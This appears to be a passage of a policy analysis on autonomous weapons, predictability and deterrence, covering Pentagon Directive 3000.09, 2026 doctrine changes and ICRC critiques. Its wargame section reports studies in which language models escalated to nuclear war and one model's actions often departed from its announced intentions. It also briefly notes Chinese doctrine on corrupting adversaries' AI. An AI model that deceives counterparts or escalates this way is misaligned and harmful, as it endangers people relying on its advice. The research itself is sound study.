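Suppose the enemy would lose 100 in a war and gain 3 by advancing. If the weapons on patrol have a 5 percent chance of starting a war when he advances and a 1 percent chance when he doesn't, advancing adds an expected loss of 4, so he stays where he is. Now suppose the weapons sometimes fire at reflections and fishing boats, which raises the risk to 4 percent when he holds back but leaves it at 5 percent when he advances. Advancing then adds an expected loss of only 1, so he advances. The weapons no longer deter him, although they are four times as likely to start a war when he holds back. An opaque machine works like Schelling's box only if the enemy knows that it is dangerous and how to reduce the danger.

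Small American garrisons abroad could not stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Robots cannot create that pressure. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) describes one substitute that could be used in South Korea. Machines would attack the North automatically once enough of its troops crossed the border, after first cutting off contact with their American commanders. South Korea would then have less reason to doubt the American commitment. But Leys warns that a software fault or a large military exercise might trigger the machines and start a war that nobody wanted.

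### When two systems react to each other

Even a commander who understands his own weapon perfectly may not foresee what it will do when it interacts with the enemy's. Altmann and Sauer give a harmless example from bookselling. In April 2011 the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers' pricing programs were reacting to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at about 0.998 times the other's, while the other set its own at about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule is predictable alone, but together they raise the price by about 27 percent a round, so a book that starts at $100 costs about $23 million after 52 rounds. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in.

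Either seller could have predicted this if he had known the other's rule. Rival armies deliberately hide their rules from each other, so neither can predict how its own weapons will behave when the two sides meet.

The 2010 stock market crash shows a similar loop. According to the first official report, by two US regulators, a fund manager's program was selling 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of these contracts and resold them rapidly to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster.

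The exchange where the futures traded disputed this explanation, objecting that the sale made up less than 9 percent of trading while it was under way. Prosecutors charged a London-based trader in 2015, and he pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and placing fake orders, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash. Regulators had months to study detailed trading records, and people still disagree about the cause. After a clash between two swarms, each government would have only its own side's records and perhaps a few minutes to decide how to respond.

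The fall in the futures market stopped after the exchange's software suspended trading for five seconds. Altmann and Sauer point out that such circuit breakers depend on an authority that can impose rules on every trader, and rival states have no such authority over them. Scharre calls the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war."

Altmann and Sauer worry most about two hostile swarms patrolling close to each other during a political crisis. Their software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, so one swarm might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fire before it loses the chance. Neither side could have tested this encounter beforehand. In the Cold War, people had between 10 and 30 minutes to check a warning of ballistic missiles, and in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov used that time to judge correctly that a warning was false. Altmann and Sauer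 acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to a war in which only one side has such weapons. It also assumes that no person has to approve the shot.

Speed also gives frightened commanders a reason to shoot first. Suppose that suffering the first strike would cost a side 100, and that striking first would cost it S, because it would still have to fight a war. If it thinks the enemy will strike with probability p, waiting costs 100p on average, so it should strike when

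p > S / 100

If S is 80, striking first makes sense only if a commander is more than 80 percent sure that the enemy will attack. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to reward the side that attacks first, because defenders would struggle to stop a cheap attack from many directions. If that lowers S to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how each side's fear of the other's fear might multiply the danger. Suppose that S is 30 and that each side sees a 10 percent chance of the other's machines firing by mistake. That is too little to justify a first strike. But each side knows that the other is making the same calculation. If it sees a 25 percent chance that the other's commanders will strike out of fear, the total is

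0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.325

and it should strike. Neither the fear of a mistake nor the fear of a frightened enemy would have been enough alone.

Leys doubts that engineers can remove the unpredictability that causes these fears, because a perfectly predictable weapon would lose to a more adaptable one. He doesn't expect experience to help much either, since armies will keep replacing their systems, and lessons from a clash between two old systems may not apply to newer ones.

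Unpredictable weapons can also make a war harder to end. In one of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships, and then both countries destroy each other's communications. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but one of the submarines, which nobody can reach, sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China breaks off the talks. The United States benefited during the fighting because China could not find or predict the submarines, but at the ceasefire it needed to promise that they would stop attacking and could not.

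### Wargames and simulated crises

Researchers have had no real crisis between rival autonomous forces to study, so the evidence comes from games. In 2020 Wong and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, described one in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. People played governments in a fictional East Asian conflict in which both sides had autonomous weapons. The players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems in order to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A game like this can show how a crisis might escalate and how players reason about it, but not how likely escalation is, because another group might have played differently.

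Other researchers have replaced the human players with language models. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional nations for two simulated weeks. All five models escalated at times, in patterns that were hard to predict. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and responded strongly to changes in the scenario's framing. Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced.

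*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, some of which lasted 40 turns. On each turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more violent one, and only that player learned that it was an accident.

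At least one accident happened in 86 percent of the games. In one of them, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly made threats that went further than its actions, so Gemini forecast a conventional attack on the final turn. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign, which it described as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed territory. The accident rule turned this into all-out war. Gemini's forecast would have been badly wrong even without the accident, because it relied on how GPT-5.2 had behaved under less pressure. GPT-5.2 won none of its games against other models without a deadline and 75 percent of those with one.

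Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight concession options.

Payne's results give little support to unpredictability as a strategy. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with 72 to 75 percent for the other two models, and it often described its unpredictability as a tool. It won 4 of its 12 games against the other models, fewer than either of them. But Payne's instructions described one of the two national leaders as unpredictable, so some of this behavior may have come from the instructions. Credibility did not prevent war either. When Claude played against a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, and both were using nuclear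 weapons by the fourth turn.

Each model appears only 14 times in Payne's counts, counting its game against itself twice, so a different outcome in one game would change its rate of nuclear use by about 7 percentage points. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story.

Even with larger samples, the models would still be choosing from a list that Payne wrote, and their bad choices would still harm no one. The results show how three models tend to behave under particular instructions, but they do not give the probability of a nuclear war or show how a president would treat a model's advice. They show even less about the radar-seeking munition, which has no language model on board. Payne considers simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human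 reasoning.

A direct test of whether the enemy's uncertainty is dangerous would show some players the opponent's decision rule and hide it from others. Payne instead varied the models and the scenarios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends model testing to decisions about the spread and control of nuclear weapons.

### Whether uncertainty makes leaders careful

Leaders who know that nobody can foresee what the machines will do may avoid confrontations. Schelling saw a similar effect in the crisis over Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. He suggested that the Chinese and Russians may have held back because they felt that neither side fully understood how small wars become bigger ones. They could have believed this even if they were sure that the Americans would act carefully.

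Leys gives two further reasons why machines might calm a crisis. If a Russian air-defense battery shot down a Turkish jet and Russia blamed its targeting software, nobody could check the claim, but it would give the United States grounds to call for inspections instead of air strikes. Governments also face less pressure to retaliate over the loss of a machine. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January 2016 caused a public outcry in the United States, but the reaction was muted that December when China seized one of the US Navy's underwater drones.

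Both effects have drawbacks, as Leys recognizes. Other governments may hold the owner responsible for an accident anyway, and a government that had ordered an attack could falsely call it an accident. Leaders may also send uncrewed patrols to places where they would not risk a pilot. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". The overall risk of war then depends on how many more crises occur and how much less dangerous each one is. For example, two crises in a decade, each with a 3 percent chance of leading to war, give a total risk of about 6 percent, while eight crises at 1 percent each give about 8 percent.

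Caution also helps only while leaders can still act on it. A cautious president can keep his swarms a hundred miles from the other side's, but if he has already sent them closer, their software will respond to the glint of sunlight before anyone tells him about it.

A government could give its rivals less to fear without revealing its tactics. For example, it could announce that its uncrewed aircraft will never fire first in peacetime and will turn away from foreign aircraft at five kilometers, while keeping their routes and maneuvers secret. The operating limits that protect its own side could then also help reassure its rivals.

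The rival would have to take the announcement largely on trust. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let others inspect the software that runs its weapons, and an owner could change it back within minutes of an inspection. Even if the rival saw the aircraft turn away every time during months of calm, the owner might load different rules in a crisis.

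## How military doctrine and its critics weigh the two aims

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses such weapons. It covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones. The Pentagon issued the first version in November 2012. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted that version, annotated the 2023 one in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023).

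The directive sets out which weapons need extra scrutiny but bans no type of weapon, although an article on the national security website Lawfare describes a widespread belief, even inside the department, that it does. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces put it into use, unless it falls into one of several exempt groups.

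### The version in force

The latest revision took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that it made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". He attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, which was one reason it called the policy an inadequate response to the risks.

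In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the defense secretary 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. In late July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The 2023 text stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it.

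### Commanders' intentions and adaptive adversaries

Under the directive, designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing, training and doctrine must then give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will do three things:

- function "as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures;
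- complete its attacks within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what its commander and operator intend, or else break off or get further input from the operator;
- withstand faults and surprises well enough to keep failures unlikely and their consequences small.

The first requirement brings the two aims close together. An adversary who adapts has usually learned something about the weapon, so the drafters assumed that the enemy would study it and still expected it to work. But they did not require the weapon to be unpredictable to the enemy. A munition would meet the requirement even if the radar crew could predict its behavior perfectly, as long as the crew could not counter it.

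The words "as anticipated" leave open what a commander should be able to anticipate. Other clauses partly answer this for each of the four things someone might forecast about a weapon.

| Object of the forecast | What the Pentagon asks for |
|---|---|
| The next action | Controls that show operators which actions the system will perform and which they must perform themselves |
| The range of possible actions | Limits on time, area and other conditions that match the commander's intentions, and a design that accounts for risks to things nobody means to hit |
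| The result | Tests of effectiveness under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action |
| The conditions of failure | Training in the weapon's limitations, including those that enemy action may cause, and monitoring for changes in its surroundings |

A radar-seeking munition that chose its approach at random inside a fixed square could therefore satisfy the directive. Its crew would not know its next turn but would know the square, the permitted targets, the usual success rate and the conditions that cause misses. In this respect the directive reconciles the two aims, because it leaves designers free to make individual movements hard to predict.

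These requirements concern commanders and trained operators. Under them, the weapon must not hit friendly pilots or neighboring units, but those people need not be able to foresee what it will do. The Tornado's crew in 2003 belonged to the second group.

The directive gives less guidance when a change that makes a weapon better against the enemy also makes it harder for its owner to predict. Its glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. One of the department's under secretaries is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figure.

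Some invented numbers show how much depends on that judgment. Suppose that a force must destroy 200 radars and can choose between two munitions. One has a fixed policy, succeeds in half its launches and attacks something it shouldn't in 1 launch out of 10,000. The other adapts its tactics, succeeds in four launches out of five and makes a wrong attack in 1 out of 1,000. The job takes 400 launches of the fixed munition or 250 of the adaptive one, so the expected number of wrong attacks is

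fixed: 400 / 10,000 = 0.04
adaptive: 250 / 1,000 = 0.25

The fixed munition looks about six times safer, but the enemy's radar crews will study it. If they cut its success rate to 5 percent, the job will take 4,000 launches, with 0.4 wrong attacks expected, making it the more dangerous choice. The two munitions are equally dangerous when the fixed one succeeds 8 percent of the time. A weapon that the enemy can predict may therefore harm more bystanders, because its owner has to launch so many.

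The comparison also makes the adaptive munition look better than it should, because its error rate is harder to measure and may rise as the munition changes. The wording would let the reviewing officials approve either munition.

### Changing a weapon without losing track of it

The Pentagon wants weapons that engineers can change quickly. Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system's algorithms on new data. Before approving a weapon for use, senior officials must verify that engineers could correct unintended behavior promptly. But any change after the first operational tests needs further testing to check that it has not weakened critical safety features.

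To organize these tests, the directive uses the idea of an operating state, which reflects the status of the system at a given moment, and a state transition matrix, which shows how the system can pass from one state to another. The munition might have three states:

| From | To searching | To diving | To returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | yes | yes | yes |
| Diving | yes, if the signal disappears | yes | no |
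| Returning | no | no | yes |

Suppose the enemy starts switching off radars whenever a munition approaches. The engineers respond by adding a fourth state, waiting, in which the munition circles over the last known position of a silent radar. The matrix grows from 9 entries to 16. Testers have to find out how the munition behaves while it waits, and whether it can pass from waiting to diving without a fresh signal. Because the matrix has changed, the Pentagon's director of operational testing may also order new tests of the whole weapon.

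This procedure suits handwritten software better than learned policies. If engineers retrain the network that recognizes radars, the munition still searches, dives and returns, so its matrix can stay the same even if the munition now dives at different things. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the matrix doesn't show testers what to test.

A munition that kept learning in flight would be even harder to approve under the rule. Officials could approve it only by treating the learning method as part of the system they had tested. They would then have to be confident about every policy the method might produce, including those the enemy steered it toward. The directive calls for testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" but does not specify how they should do so.

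A modified weapon must go back to the senior officials if it differs substantially from the approved one. These differences include changes in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets and the countermeasures its owners expect from the enemy. So the Pentagon accepts that a new enemy tactic can make old evidence about a modified weapon insufficient. Owners of an unmodified weapon must still watch for changes in its surroundings that call for more tests.

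Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment, such as incoming missiles. Patriot and Aegis probably qualify, despite the shootdowns of 2003 and 1988. These systems must still pass the ordinary tests, but their exemption depends on their task and supervision, not on how well their operators can foresee their behavior.

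The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. An enemy who has just found a way to defeat a weapon would create such a need. The waiver does not apply to the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive.

### What the Pentagon changed in 2026

While the directive awaited its update, other documents moved American policy toward more autonomy. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which is how the armed forces decide what to attack. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters read the unpublished text, which describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to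 adopt completely autonomous systems".

In Scharre's terms, this would move people from in the loop to on the loop, and perhaps later out of it, so commanders would depend more on their forecast before launch. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be consistent with the new chapter, since the official was describing present systems and the chapter concerns future ones.

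The June memorandum puts more weight on control. The White House wants the yearly reviews of the directive to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A system could meet that standard and still be hard to predict. For example, a drone swarm that attacks only on a commander's order respects the chain of command, even if the commander cannot tell which ridge it will cross.

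CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Commanders would then need to foresee how the software connecting many sensors and weapons behaves, as well as how each munition behaves. The Patriot battery that shot down the Hornet illustrates the difference. Its missile fired because of an order and a mode setting at two separate levels of command.

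The Pentagon also began to reorganize on 30 September, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth started Project Agincourt, a plan to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The command is still only a concept, and parts of it may need new laws, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate Armed Services Committee bill would create a similar command and give it authority over operational testing. That authority could shorten the time between a new enemy tactic and a tested response, but it would also let the organization that wants the weapons judge the evidence about them. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the Pentagon published a timetable on 3 December, while support in Congress looked doubtful.

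### Adaptation inside the commander's constraints

David Petraeus, a retired American general, and his co-author Flanagan accept much more adaptation than the directive seems to expect. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), they predict formations of machines that are autonomous from launch and coordinate without people. These systems would "adapt their execution within commander-set constraints" and choose among authorized actions when they lose contact. People would watch them and could redirect or stop them while communications lasted.

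The commander would do most of his work before the battle, specifying what success looks like, which actions the machines may and may not take, where and how long they may operate, and when they must abort. For example, he might let them strike armored vehicles in a certain corridor but require a person's confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. He would therefore need to foresee the range of actions and the desired result, but would leave the individual moves to the formation.

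Intent written in this form shares a difficulty with Corbett's key tasks for drones. Petraeus and Flanagan also want the commander to specify what a system should do in conditions that he did not anticipate. He can give a general instruction, such as to return or wait, but the system must first detect that conditions are unusual. If a sensor mistook warm radiators for people, the system would detect nothing unusual and never start the fallback. The 500-meter rule fails in a similar way if a school has moved into a building that the map shows as a warehouse.

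Their evidence comes mostly from Ukraine, where both sides' drones increasingly switch to onboard programming after jamming cuts their links. They describe an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024 in which a Ukrainian brigade used only uncrewed machines in the opening attack, exposed no soldiers and lost no machine to jamming. They acknowledge that people controlled the machines remotely and coordinated them over shared video. The assault therefore shows that uncrewed forces can take part in a coordinated attack, but it does not test an autonomous formation. Their forecast that the side that waits for human approval will lose is still unproven.

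Petraeus and Flanagan expect these formations to beat an enemy by speed, finding and exploiting brief opportunities before he can respond. Boyd, the Air Force colonel who compared combat to two competing cycles of decision, wanted his side to be irregular as well as fast, but Petraeus and Flanagan make little use of irregularity. If an enemy knew that a formation always attacked the first armored vehicle to enter a corridor, he could send a decoy, and greater speed would only make the formation waste its munitions sooner.

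They do recognize that enemies learn, and they warn that a technique that works on Monday may be obsolete by Friday. Ukraine updates its drone software every two weeks, while NATO takes 15 to 20 months to revise its doctrine. At those rates, Ukrainian units would go through more than 30 software versions during one revision of the doctrine that explained how to use it.

Frequent updates give the enemy less time to exploit what it learns about any one version, but they also give commanders less time to get to know it. Simulated tests might fit into two weeks, while flight tests of the whole weapon, new training and a second senior review probably would not. Ukraine accepts this because it is fighting for survival. An air force that flies uncrewed jets beside its own pilots in peacetime has less reason to accept it.

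In March, Petraeus and Flanagan complained that the United States had no joint doctrine for autonomous formations and no major command assigned to write it. The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would address the second complaint if Congress and the Pentagon establish it.

### Chinese doctrine on attacking AI

Petraeus and Flanagan report that China is investing heavily in "intelligentized warfare", which uses AI in command, targeting and the coordination of forces. Its military, the People's Liberation Army, has also published doctrine on attacking an adversary's AI by corrupting its data, disrupting its algorithms and using electronic warfare.

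An attack of this kind, like the false transmitters that taught the munitions to ignore a radar signal, can let the attacker predict a weapon's behavior better than its owner can. An army that expects such attacks has reason to enforce its most important limits with something other than a learned policy, as run-time assurance does, and to protect the position data the monitor relies on.

This account, by two Americans urging their own government to hurry, is about how China might attack other countries' systems. It is not evidence of how much freedom Chinese commanders would give their own machines, or whether they would put surprise ahead of control.

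### What the critics want to rule out

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In November 2026 it again urged states to prohibit these weapons and autonomous weapons that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

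A weapon with a completely regular flight path could fail this test. If a munition flies the same parallel lines every night but sometimes dives at hospital equipment for reasons nobody understands, its crew can predict its movements but not its effects. A munition that approaches from a random direction might pass, even though it surprises the enemy, if it is used in a stretch of sea that contains only enemy warships.

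The same munition might be acceptable over open sea but not near a busy port. A treaty that sorted weapons into permitted and forbidden types would not account for this difference unless it also regulated where and for how long forces could use them.

Some campaigners go further and call autonomous weapons unpredictable by design. This charge could mean three things.

- *Designers want the weapon to be unpredictable.* This is true of a system that draws its routes at random, but its owner can know the odds and, with the seed, the route. The Pentagon's directive points the other way, since it tells designers to provide clear controls and sources of data that the relevant personnel can explain.
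- *The user does not choose the particular target.* In this sense the charge is correct by definition, but it concerns the next action. The user may still know the only area in which an attack can happen and the only types of object that can trigger one.
- *The method of building the weapon makes its behavior obscure.* This applies to many learned policies, but not to a simple radar-seeking weapon with a short handwritten rule.

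The campaigners' strongest point concerns the second meaning, since the operator of a weapon like the Harpy has to judge the likely harm to civilians across a whole area. But this difficulty grows with the area, the time and the number of civilians, so it does not show that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in the sense that matters to the ICRC. The charge is also less precise because, as Just Security points out, people often use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous" interchangeably.

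The ICRC and the Pentagon differ less over the standard a weapon should meet than over who should decide whether it does and what should happen if it doesn't. The ICRC asks whether people can "sufficiently" predict a weapon's effects, and the Pentagon asks whether tests give "sufficient" confidence. The ICRC wants a binding treaty that bans weapons that fall short, while the Pentagon leaves the decision to its own officials, who can approve a weapon, refuse it or seek a waiver.

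Critics can point to evidence that the Pentagon applies its own guidelines unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including weapons and decision aids. Four of the ten said their project's requirements did not follow the principles in a 2021 memo on responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten positions by February.

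The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and it concerned the memo, not the directive. Most of the teams had at least begun to follow the memo. Even so, the Pentagon would learn through monitoring that a weapon's surroundings or the enemy's tactics had changed enough to make old tests unreliable.

At the review conference of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in November 2026, countries gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty straight away.

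### How each position treats the enemy

The positions differ most in how they treat the enemy. The table also includes the Army's operations manual, FM 3-0.

| Position | What someone must foresee | Who must foresee it | The enemy's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon directive | That the weapon works, keeps within its limits and fails rarely | Commanders and trained operators | He adapts, and the weapon must withstand his countermeasures |
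| Petraeus and Flanagan | The permitted and forbidden actions, and the desired result | The commander who sets them before launch | He responds too slowly |
| ICRC | The effects | By implication, whoever uses the weapon | He has no part in the test |
| Army operations manual | What neighboring units will do, with the help of simple plans | Officers and their units | He should be unprepared |

Only the operations manual treats unpredictability to the enemy as an aim in itself, and its advice on surprise concerns operations as a whole. The directive comes closest to this aim in its rules on anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, which make it harder for an enemy to capture a weapon's software and search it for weaknesses, as researchers searched KataGo. These rules protect any secrets a weapon has, but they do not require it to have secrets or to vary its behavior.

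The two documents can conflict. Under the manual, a commander should avoid regularity and do what the enemy does not expect, but under the directive he must use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, training and approval. Suppose his munitions have always attacked from the sea, and testers have studied them only there. The enemy's crews face the sea, so an approach through the hills behind them would be a surprise. But nobody knows how the sensors behave among the hills, where signals reflect off the slopes and a town has radio masts.

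If the testers had also flown the munition over hills, the commander could surprise the enemy with that route and still predict how the munition would behave. Test programs could deliberately cover unusual uses of a weapon, including some that its owners keep in reserve. Without those tests, the directive puts his own side's ability to predict the weapon ahead of surprising the enemy, so he has to attack from the sea again or send something else.
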